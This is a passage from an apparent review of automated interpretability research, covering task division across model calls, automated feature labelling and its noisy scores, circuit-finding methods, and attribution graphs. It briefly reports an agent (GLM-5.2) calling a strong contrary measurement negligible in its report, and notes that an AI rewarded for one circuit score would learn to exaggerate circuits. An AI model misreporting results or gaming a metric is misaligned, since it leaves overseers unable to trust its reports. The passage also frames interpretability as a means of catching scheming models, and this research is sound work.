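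Voting fails if the model tends to make the same mistake on a step every time. Meyerson and colleagues reduced this risk by discarding any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, instead of trying to repair it. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model's reasoning had become confused and circular. When they simulated looser rules, the first two votes on a step were both wrong far more often than expected by chance. Even with the strict rules, one step took 18 rounds of voting for no obvious reason. Two of the wrong answers came from reading a peg's list of disks backwards.

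The main limitation is that Meyerson and colleagues knew the steps in advance. Their prompt contained the strategy, so each call only had to apply a rule to a position, which a short conventional program could also have done. They say that they tested execution, not insight, and that finding a good way to divide a problem automatically is an open question. Their method also needs steps small enough that the model is likely to find the right answer and no wrong answer is more likely.

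In a smaller experiment, the model also did the dividing. In some calls it proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, and in others it voted on the proposals. The system then repeated this on the pieces. With enough votes, it solved every problem with five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but multiplication has one right answer and school textbooks explain how to split it up.

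### Parallel and sequential work

Most tasks don't come with a strategy to put in the prompt. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single AI agent with teams of agents on six sets of tasks where the agents had to work out their own strategy. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in 260 combinations of model, task set and team. Single agents and teams got the same prompts, tools and total text budget. In some teams, the agents worked alone and the system joined their results. In others, a coordinating agent handed out and checked the work, the agents debated among themselves, or both.

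Teams helped most on work that could be done in parallel. On questions of the kind a junior financial analyst might answer, single agents succeeded 34.9% of the time and teams with a coordinator 63.1%, a relative gain of 81%. Every type of team did at least 57% better than single agents. One agent could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations, and the coordinator combined their findings.

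Teams did worse than single agents on sequential work. On Minecraft planning tasks, in which each crafting step depends on the state left by earlier steps, single agents succeeded 56.8% of the time. The best type of team succeeded 34.6% of the time, teams with a coordinator 28.2%, and agents working in isolation 17.0%. In one example, a single agent crafted a stone wall in three moves by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting needed doing. Messages between the agents took up text that they could have used for reasoning.

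Teams made little difference on most of the remaining tasks. For example, single agents fixed 52.2% of a set of real software bugs, while teams fixed 44.4% to 51.1%. Kim and colleagues used only 20 of these tasks per combination, so differences of a few points mean little.

In the six sets of tasks that Kim and colleagues tested, teams tended to stop helping once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If this also holds for newer and stronger models, dividing the work will help with fewer and fewer tasks. However, six sets is a small sample, and their statistical model explains less than half of the variation in results. Only the link between a single agent's score and the results held up in all their checks. The fixed budget also put teams at a disadvantage, so a laboratory willing to pay for extra votes and checks, as Meyerson and colleagues were, could get more out of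 dividing the work.

Strict dependence between steps, which Kim and colleagues blame for the planning failures, cannot fully explain them. Each move in the Towers of Hanoi also depends on the one before it, yet Meyerson and colleagues divided that puzzle into a million pieces. Each of their model calls had the rule for the next move and could pass on everything that mattered in a few lines. The Minecraft agents had no such rule, and many of their tasks were too short to be worth dividing.

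### Which of these conditions interpretability meets

Dividing a problem tended to work when somebody already knew the method, when a worker could quickly read everything relevant, when mistakes were easy to spot or outvote, or when the parts did not depend on each other. None of the experiments varied these conditions one at a time, so it is hard to tell how much each matters. A problem doesn't need to meet all of them, since division worked on the financial tasks, which had no fixed method, and on the Hanoi puzzle, whose moves were not independent.

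Feature labelling meets most of these conditions. An AI can label one feature without knowing the labels of the others, and it can test each label on new text straight away. Voting would be less useful, because copies of the same model shown the same texts might well agree on a misleading label. This could have happened with the feature about cryptographic keys.

Activation patching has a known procedure too, and an AI can patch each head in a separate run. But the combined results can be misleading, because backup heads, like those in the indirect object identification circuit, can hide how much another head matters.

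Explaining what the parts do looks more like the relay. A worker can't say why an inhibition head matters without knowing what the name movers do with its output, and the notes a newcomer has to read get longer as the explanation grows. If the finished explanation fails a test, workers get as little help finding the mistake as the 41 players got from the wrong final answer.

Ambitious interpretability also lacks a strategy to put in the prompt. Nobody has yet explained even GPT-2 small completely, so nobody can list the steps that would do it. Experiments like the Hanoi run provide little evidence about the work of finding those steps.

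## Feature labelling and what its scores measure

Researchers automated feature labelling before most of their other work, partly because it is so easy to divide.

### Labelling every neuron in a model

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger relative of GPT-2 small with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of class notes, describe the procedure for one neuron:

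1. Run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 pieces of text and record the neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the 20 pieces with the strongest activations and ask it for a short label.
3. Give GPT-4 the label and some test text, without the activations, and ask it to predict the activation on each token.
4. Compute the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

If $s_t$ is the predicted activation on token $t$, $a_t$ is the real one, and bars mark averages, the score is

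$$\rho=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)(a_t-\bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t-\bar s)^2\,\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}}$$

In simulation scoring, a score of 1 means that the predictions made from a label rise and fall exactly in step with the neuron's activity, and 0 means that they have no linear relation to it. Most neurons are active so rarely that a random sample of text may contain almost no activity, so the researchers also scored labels on a mixture of random text and text that activates the neuron strongly.

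The 2023 team also had a stricter test, which replaces the neuron's real activations in the running network with GPT-4's predictions and measures how much the next-token probabilities change. It took too much compute for general use, and the correlation between predicted and real activations seemed a reasonable substitute. Leo Gao, a member of the team, still favours the stricter kind of test.

OpenAI announced that over 1,000 neurons, about 0.33% of the total, had labels that scored at least 0.8. It added that most of these neurons were not very interesting and that the vast majority of labels scored poorly. In layer 10, according to Atkinson and Feucht, the average neuron scored 0.147 on the mixed text. Bills and colleagues then looked for better things to label. They started from a random direction in the activations, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to fit GPT-4's predictions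 more closely, and repeated the process. The average score rose to 0.718. A direction chosen this way might be a real feature of the network or just easy to describe.

GPT-4's labels were worse than human ones, and scores dropped sharply as the labelled model grew. Larger labelling models did better, and GPT-4 also did better when it revised its labels after looking for counterexamples.

### Cheaper tests

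Sparse autoencoders gave researchers millions of features to label. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave the open model Llama 3.1 70B a set of 40 short passages for each feature, with the active tokens marked, and asked it for a label. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200, while scoring the labels by simulation with the same model would cost at least $36,000.

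Their cheaper tests treat a label as a way to sort text by whether the feature is active. They compared the tests with human ratings of 81 labels against 700 passages.

| Test | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 features | Rank correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation on each token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides which passages activate the feature | $588 | 0.59 |
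| Fuzzing | Decides whether someone has marked the right tokens in a passage | $676 | 0.69 |
| Embedding | Measures how close the label and the passage are in meaning | About $50 | 0.32 |

A label that names the right word but omits its context can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test.

Unlike the four tests, which concern the text that activates a feature, intervention scoring concerns the feature's effect on what the model writes. The researchers strengthen the feature while the model writes, then measure how much more likely the scoring model finds the label after reading that text than after reading the model's ordinary writing. They compare interventions only at equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes any model repeat itself predictably.

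Some features are much easier to label by their effect on the model's output than by the text that activates them. One feature in layer 32 of Google's Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. Among the features tested in that layer, those with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher intervention scores. Scoring labels only on activating text would therefore discard some good ones.

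### How stable the scores are

Recent averages are much higher than 0.147, although the studies used different models and text. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) reports that features of Pythia-160M, a small open model, had mean simulation scores of 0.57 to 0.71, depending on the collection of text. Mean detection scores were 0.66 to 0.69, where guessing gives 0.5.

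The individual feature scores behind these averages are very noisy. Van der Ben and colleagues rescored the same features after changing one thing at a time, and measured the share of the variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. This share is 1 if every feature keeps its score exactly, and they call anything below 0.5 poor. When they drew a new random sample of activating examples from the same collection, the share was about zero for simulation and between 0.07 and 0.18 for detection. The ten best-scoring features from one sample overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as two random lists would.

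Simulation and detection did much better when the researchers only reworded the labels, with values from 0.82 to 0.93. Fuzzing stayed at about 0.25 even then, although it had agreed best with the human raters in Paulo and colleagues' study. The choice among three sparse autoencoder designs accounted for less of the variation than the way the test was run. Van der Ben and colleagues studied only two models and about 250 features per experiment. Some features may also rightly score differently on different text because they are specialised, but specialisation cannot explain the changes between samples of the same text.

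Separate scoring relies on a check after every step, but a laboratory that accepts or rejects each label on a single small sample will often decide by chance. It can average over many samples instead, but this makes scoring, which already costs far more than labelling, even more expensive.

### Agents that revise labels and search for features

A person who doubts a label would normally try some new text. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a system in which language models do the same. Its explaining agent starts with one or more candidate labels. For each, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not, runs them through the model and scores the label on seven measures:

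- detection and fuzzing
- a rating of how well each prompt fits the label, compared between active and silent prompts
- the closeness in meaning between the label and the active prompts, compared with the silent ones
- the statistical significance of the gap in activation between the two sets of prompts, and, as a separate measure, its size
- another model's overall rating of the label

The agent ranks the candidate labels on each measure, averages the ranks, looks at the weakest measures and writes new candidates. When two labels with different meanings do about equally well, it reports both and marks the feature as responding to several things.

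In one example, a standard single-pass label described a feature as expressions of "knowledge and understanding" about technology and troubleshooting. The revised labels identified the text as informal French, which mattered more.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked first for 79.2% of features with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. But each comparison included one original label and up to four revised ones. If all five were equally good, a revised label would rank first 80% of the time by chance. Claude's figure is 50 of 60 features, where chance would give 48. With GPT-4o mini, the original label ranked first 36.6% of the time, nearly double the 20% expected by chance. These counts don't show that revision helps on average, though they don't measure how much better the top-ranked label was.

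The system's other agent looks for features instead of explaining a given one. It starts with groups of prompts, such as prompts in different languages. For each feature, it tests whether activations are higher in one group than in the rest, corrects for the huge number of tests, discards small differences and ranks what is left. Another model then screens the candidates and keeps between 0.2% and 4% of them. The remaining features for five language families, and for coding, mathematics and harmful content, were all more active on the matching prompts than on random ones. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the features were selected for the same kind of difference. Better evidence is that the agent found neurons that Gao's team had already identified by hand in one of the easy-to-read models the team trains.

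*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents search for features. Ten agents searched a dictionary of 131,072 features from Gemma 2 9B for the best feature for each of 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or job postings. An agent could submit its own text to see which features were most active on it, or measure features it already suspected. Each agent chose how many tests to run before submitting one feature per concept.

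Tan and colleagues compared that feature with one that human experts chose. Rank measures how prominent the feature is among all features on text about the concept, with the experts' feature fixed at 100. Activation measures how cleanly the feature separates such text from similar-looking and unrelated text. Steering measures how much more the model writes about the concept, or in the language, when the researchers strengthen the feature. The overall score is the unweighted average of the three scores. The table gives the top four agents and the weakest.

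| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's feature | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents came close to the experts at finding features that respond to the right text, but fell far short at finding features that control what the model writes. Some of the expert features came from a public collection built for steering, which probably widens the second gap.

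The agents were often good at designing tests. When looking for a feature about cats, Claude Opus 5 tried "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter", saw a strong response to both, and rejected a feature that was only detecting the letters. The agents were less reliable at interpreting results. On the Portuguese task, the same model wrote matching sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and English, then submitted a feature that was more active on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). GLM-5.2 submitted a feature for clinical symptoms that had responded strongly to a medical history without any symptoms, and described that response as negligible in its report. A person checking a label would need to look at the measurements as well as the agent's summary.

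The overall score also depends on how a good feature is defined. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered the model slightly better than the expert's (88.8 against 85.0). But it was only weakly active, so it scored 4 out of 100 for rank and 64 overall.

### Rare features and false alarms

A label can score well on these tests even if the feature is silent on most of the tokens the label picks out in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 1,000, and a reader using its label correctly classifies 95% of active tokens and 95% of silent ones. The label scores 95% on a test with equal numbers of each. In a million tokens of ordinary text, the reader would flag 950 of the 1,000 active tokens, but also 49,950 of the 999,000 silent ones. The feature would be active on only about 1.9% of the flagged tokens.

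More generally, if the feature is active on a share $p$ of tokens, and the reader flags a share $r$ of the active tokens and a share $f$ of the silent ones, the share of flagged tokens that are right is

$$\frac{pr}{pr+(1-p)f}$$

The table keeps $r$ at 95% and changes only the false alarms.

| False alarms on silent tokens | Score on a balanced test | Flagged tokens that are right, feature active on 1 in 1,000 | Same, feature active on 1 in 50,000 |
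|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95.0% | 1.9% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 97.0% | 8.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 49% | 1.9% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 90% | 16% |

The last column is realistic, because when Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through Gemma 2 9B, 30% of the features in its 131,000-feature dictionaries were active no more than 200 times, or at most one token in 50,000. Their tests used 100 activating and 100 non-activating examples per feature. A label with a 1% false alarm rate has about a 37% chance of getting all 100 non-activating examples right.

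In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues found errors of this kind in OpenAI's best labels. They took 300 neurons whose labels had scored at least 0.8, and for each one collected sentences that fitted the label and sentences that activated the neuron. The neurons were active on only 64% of the text that fitted their labels, and only 50% of the text that activated them fitted their labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday. Among these 300, neurons with higher original scores did not have more accurate labels.

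They explain the high scores with an invented example. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", and its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The original score used ten passages, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random ones contains it is about 0.5%, so the error almost never lowers the label's score. EleutherAI makes a similar point with a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Simulation scoring favours broad labels, so it would score "the word stop" too highly.

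How much this matters depends on how people use the labels. Someone who wants to know why a feature is active can tolerate many false alarms, because the label only has to fit the case at hand. But that person needs the other error rate to be low. If half the activity of a neuron labelled "deception" comes from text unrelated to deception, its activity is poor evidence of deception.

Predicting the network from its labels is much harder. In the dictionaries that Paulo and colleagues studied, fewer than 60 features are active on any token. If a reader used labels with a 5% false alarm rate to predict which of 131,072 features are active, they would wrongly mark about 6,550 as active. Even at 0.01%, they would wrongly mark about 13, compared with the fewer than 60 that are active. This may partly explain why every existing technique scores zero on Gao's strictest tests.

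Better sampling would fix some of this. A laboratory can test labels on text that seems like it should activate a feature but does not, as the agents did with "Copycat killer", and on a much larger amount of ordinary text. Detecting a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 takes tens of thousands of tokens on which the feature is inactive, for each feature.

### Good labels for untrained networks

A label can also be accurate without revealing anything the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on normal Pythia models and on copies with random parameters. They labelled 100 features from each autoencoder and scored the labels by fuzzing. For the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the random copies overlapped with those for the trained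 model. When they fed the trained model fresh noise in place of each token as a control, the scores fell to about chance.

The labels for the random networks may be correct. Even in a random network, the same word produces much the same activations each time, so a sparse autoencoder can find a direction for that word. The researchers found that features from random networks mostly responded to one token or a few, in early and late layers alike. In the trained models, features responded to a progressively wider range of tokens in later layers, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. Fuzzing scores did not reflect this difference.

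Others had found the opposite in other settings. Anthropic researchers reported in 2023 that automated scores distinguished trained single-layer networks from random ones, and a 2024 study of models trained on chess games found much more meaningful structure in them than in random models. Heap and colleagues also saw a wider gap in their smaller models. They doubt that the chess result applies to language, where concepts tend to be rare and to have their own words, so some of the structure is already in the text. Their result means that an average score cannot show whether sparse autoencoders learned anything useful from a trained model unless someone runs the same test on a random network. They say it does not mean that the autoencoders learn nothing useful from trained models.

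High intervention scores might be harder to get this way, because the feature has to change what a model writes. Huang and colleagues ran a similar test on OpenAI's labels, using tasks such as completing "The year after 2023 is". They replaced the value of a supposed year neuron with its value from a prompt about a different year, then checked whether the answer changed to match. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concepts in their labels.

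### What labels leave unexplained

At $200 per million labels, a company could afford to label every feature in a large model, although nobody would have time to read all the labels. Even an accurate label would describe only the text on which a feature is active, not what the feature does in the network. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that responds to full stops. The neuron might cause the network to begin the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the network count sentences, and its label would be the same in either case.

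Labels also don't explain how the network computes a feature from earlier ones. OpenAI warned that a label with a high score could fail on unusual text because it only describes a correlation. This is a problem for catching a scheming model, since the text that matters most might be unlike anything in the sample. In Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens, 15% of the features in the large Gemma dictionaries were never active, so there was nothing from which to write a label. Some features may represent things that people have no words for, and whatever the sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct has no feature to label.

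Most of the explanation lies in how features affect each other. Two layers with 131,072 features each have about 17 billion possible connections between them. Most are probably negligible, but someone still has to find the ones that matter and trace the circuits they form.

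## Locating and tracing circuits

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for the Mary and John sentences largely by hand. Programs can now do much of that search, because testing or estimating the importance of each connection doesn't require understanding what the connection does.

### Testing connections one at a time

A search program treats the network as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and blocks of neurons, and an edge runs from each node to every later node that receives its output. A person supplies the prompts, an altered version of each prompt, and a metric for the behaviour, usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one.

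*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an early program of this kind. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the signal from the original prompt with the signal from the altered one, and removes the edge if the behaviour barely changes. The remaining edges form the circuit. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges at this level of detail. When the task was to finish a sentence about a war with a year later than the war's first, ACDC kept 68 edges, and people had already found all of them by hand.

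*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes ACDC, describes the search as greedy, meaning it never reconsiders an edge it has removed. The result can depend on the order of the tests. The search is also slow because each edge needs its own run of the network.

Researchers first scored circuit-finding programs by comparing their circuits with ones people had found by hand, and *IBCircuit* (2026) still uses this test. The test counts how many of the published components a program finds and how many others it includes. A program therefore loses points for finding a real component that people missed.

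### Estimating every connection at once

Attribution methods replace these experiments with an estimate. The backward pass, a calculation that developers also use to train networks, gives the sensitivity of the output to every activation at once. Multiplying that sensitivity by the change that patching would make gives the estimated effect:

$$\text{effect} \approx (a-a')\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

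Here $a$ is the activation on the original prompt, $a'$ is the activation on the altered prompt, and $m$ is the logit difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies this formula to every edge after a few runs, and the number of runs does not grow with the number of edges.

EAP's estimate fails where the output levels off. Suppose an activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the altered one, and the logit difference rises one-for-one with the activation up to 1, then stays flat. Patching would lower the logit difference by 1, but EAP estimates no effect because the curve is flat at 3. EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the sensitivity at several points between the two prompts. With five points, at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3, only the first lies where the curve rises. The average sensitivity is 0.2, so EAP-IG estimates a drop of 0.6, which is closer to the true drop of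 1.

The faster methods can produce much worse circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared circuits of equal size in several small language models. In the four larger models, ACDC's circuits kept 79% to 99% of the model's accuracy, while those from the faster method, EAP-IG, kept 2% to 15%. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to become faithful.

### Scoring a circuit

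Faithfulness measures how much of a behaviour the circuit reproduces without the rest of the network:

$$f=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The full network's logit difference is $m(N)$. To get $m(C)$, a program patches everything outside the circuit with values from the altered prompt, and to get $m(\varnothing)$ it patches everything. If the circuit scores 3.3, the fully patched network 0.5 and the intact network 4.0, then

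$$f=\frac{3.3-0.5}{4.0-0.5}=\frac{2.8}{3.5}=0.8$$

Wang and colleagues got 87% from a simpler calculation that did not subtract the patched baseline. That calculation would give 82.5% on these numbers.

Faithfulness can exceed 1. Some components push the model towards the wrong answer, and a circuit that omits them can prefer the right answer more strongly than the whole network does. If the circuit in the example scored 7.5, its faithfulness would be 2. Such a circuit might satisfy someone who only wants the parts that help with a task, but it is wrong as an explanation of the network.

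*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two scores. Both are based on a curve of faithfulness measured at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the network to all of it. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and zero is best. A faithfulness of 2 raises CPR, but it worsens CMD as much as a faithfulness of 0 does. CMD matches ambitious interpretability more closely.

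The circuit tests cover four tasks: the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The four models range from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and the benchmark includes only the pairs of model and task in which the model does the task well. Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to do the Mary and John task using a known circuit. The last column of the table gives the chance that a method ranks a real edge of that circuit above an edge outside it, so guessing scores about 0.5.

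| Method, on the Mary and John task | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (lower is better) | Finding the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

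Across all tasks, EAP-IG with averaging over inputs did best on both CPR and CMD. Exact patching, which EAP and EAP-IG approximate, did surprisingly badly outside GPT-2 small. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They gave exact patching fewer examples because it was so slow, and it tests each edge alone, which may not predict what happens when several edges change together.

### Newer methods and conflicting scores

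Later entrants improved on these results by combining or filtering estimates. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged the scores from four methods, which raised CPR on GPT-2 small's Mary and John task from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team recalculated its estimates on different samples of prompts and discarded edges whose effect changed sign, which mainly improved CMD.

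The largest improvement came in September 2026 with *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which gives every component a trainable score. At each training step, the method picks a circuit size at random, mostly keeps the top-scoring components, and pushes the others towards their values on the altered prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original behaviour. When the paper was written, the method led the benchmark's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

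But a circuit that matched the network at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average of 5.6 means the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the network does. Arora and colleagues point out this flaw in CPR themselves. They also note that large circuits dominate the score, and that a random ranking scores about 0.25 because its circuit eventually includes the whole network. They instead propose a measure that counts how often the circuit favours the right answer and gives more weight to small circuits.

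*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) compared the same method's published circuits with those from the team's own program, JuntaLearner. The earlier method kept its lead on CPR but did worse on CMD, averaging about 0.92 over twelve combinations of model and task, compared with about 0.24 for JuntaLearner. An AI rewarded for CPR would learn to find circuits that exaggerate the behaviour.

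JuntaLearner is also meant to deal with backup heads. Patching GPT-2 small's name movers lowers the logit difference by only 0.14, because the backups take over, while patching the backups lowers it by 0.74. This makes the backups look more important. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues also held later components at their original values, so that nothing could compensate, the drops were 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups.

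JuntaLearner patches sets of heads together and learns which sets matter. Holding later components fixed did not reliably improve it, and made all its scores worse on GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 8B. With one standard setting per model, it did about as well as exact patching of one head at a time. Its clearest advantage was speed on the largest model, where its slowest task took 14 to 16 minutes instead of 97.

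### Attribution graphs

These methods identify heads and neuron blocks, which often do several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic instead trace connections between features, in *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025). They explain one prompt at a time:

1. They train a replacement for the model's neuron blocks, which imitates the blocks' output using a small number of active features. The original model with these substitutes is the replacement model.
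2. For the chosen prompt, they add an error term at each layer and token, equal to the difference between the real neurons' output and the imitation. They also fix the attention patterns at the values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output.
3. With these values fixed, each feature's direct effect on any later feature is a simple product, so a program can calculate every connection. The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the prompt's tokens through features and error terms to the output.
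4. A program prunes the nodes and edges that contribute little to the output.
5. A person reads texts that activate the remaining features and groups similar features into supernodes.

For example, on a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a graph has a group of Texas features between "Dallas" and "Austin". The error terms keep the arithmetic exact, but they are activity the features don't explain. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph also doesn't show why a head attends to one word and not another.

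*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper from Anthropic, reported that the graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic's announcement said that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), citing the companion paper, wrote in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* that annotation alone takes one to two researcher-hours per graph. At that rate, annotating 1,000 graphs would take one person six months to a year of full-time work.

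### Automating the reading of graphs

Patel and colleagues used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, to group the features. It labels each feature, sorts the 50 most influential into groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

They tested the groups on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. In one test, a language model reads a group's description and ten feature descriptions, and picks the feature that belongs to the group. It succeeded 66.6% of the time for human groups and 80.8% for automatic groups of similar size. In a second test, which used texts instead of descriptions, both kinds of group scored about 82%. The automatic groups' lead on the first test is not very surprising, because GPT-5 mini formed them from feature descriptions. Both tests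 measure whether the features in a group resemble each other, so a group could pass without affecting the answer.

A harder test used 100 prompts like the one about Dallas, each with a known intermediate step. The automatic groups included the right state or country in 97 cases. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and amplifying it raised the probability. The method did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture known structure. It also ignores the connections between features when forming groups.

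*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does use the connections. It groups neurons by which input words drive them and which answers they promote, and a language model describes each group. It scores each description by simulation, as earlier researchers did for neuron labels, except that the scoring model predicts these influences instead of activations. For eight groups in the Dallas circuit, descriptions by a human expert and the language model had nearly the same average score on inputs (0.78 and 0.77), and the language model's descriptions scored higher on outputs (0.81 against 0.65). However, taking the best of 20 attempts inflated the language model's score.

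Interventions provide better evidence. Switching off the group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. ADAG also helped with a case nobody had solved beforehand, a prompt that sometimes got Llama 3.1 8B to give dangerous advice about pills. Switching off one group of 13 neurons raised the rate of harmful answers from 28% to 88%, although about a fifth of the answers also became incoherent.

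*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tests its labelled groups of features by suppressing the features for one place, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the answer switches to match. Disturbing any influential part of the network could also change the answer, so the paper repeats the intervention on features chosen only for their influence, with the same total influence as the labelled groups. If the labelled groups redirect the answer more often, the labels probably identify something real.

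### Why this step is easier to score

Locating a circuit is well suited to separate scoring because the prompts and the measure are fixed in advance, the output is a ranked list of components, and a program can compute faithfulness by running the network. Explaining what the components do lacks such a check. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) describes explanation as still largely manual, even though programs have made locating circuits much more efficient.

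A high faithfulness score does not mean that a circuit is small enough to understand, since the whole network has a faithfulness of exactly 1. In GPT-2 small, a circuit with 10% of the edges would have about 3,200, compared with the 68 that ACDC kept for its task about years. In half the range of sizes that CPR and CMD cover, the circuit contains more than half the network. Even circuits that people selected can be large. One of the six published circuits that *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines has 64 attention heads for tracking which object is in which box.

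Faithfulness also doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested specificity by removing each circuit and measuring the model's performance on other tasks as well as the intended one. On Qwen3 1.7B, removing EAP-IG's top heads hurt the intended behaviour about as much as the best methods did on four of five tasks. On three of the five, though, it did more damage on average to the other tasks than to the intended one. The same general-purpose heads kept appearing near the top of the rankings, so reading them as the circuit for one behaviour would be a mistake.

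People also make the choices that determine what the search can find. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the altered prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than producing the right name. A program can find a highly faithful circuit for either task, so a researcher who picked the wrong one could not tell from the score. Researchers also have to suspect a behaviour before they can choose prompts that produce it, which is a serious problem if they want to find out whether a model is scheming.

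Patel and colleagues tried to automate part of this choice. They generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting the graphs were using handwritten criteria, and reviewed the ten highest-rated themselves. Two seemed interesting. In one, the text said that a highway "begins to follow the North", and the model continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and the model went on to write "of the Flathead River". This suggests that it was already planning to name a river, which further experiments could test.

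## Explaining components: fixed procedures and agents compared

Locating a circuit produces a list of attention heads and neuron blocks but doesn't show what each one does. A language model can work that out in two ways. In a one-shot procedure, people choose the experiments in advance and the model interprets the results in a single pass. An interpretability agent chooses its own experiments and revises its hypotheses as the results come in.

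If one-shot procedures are good enough, the research can be divided into short, similar tasks, but if agents do far better, the tasks get longer and the AI makes more of the decisions.

### Early agents

Researchers at MIT built some of the first interpretability agents in 2023. *AI agents help explain other AI systems* (Gordon, 2024) describes FIND (function interpretation and description), the benchmark the researchers made to test these agents. They wrote FIND's functions themselves, so they knew the right answers. Some functions do mathematics, some edit strings of text, and some imitate neurons that respond to a concept.

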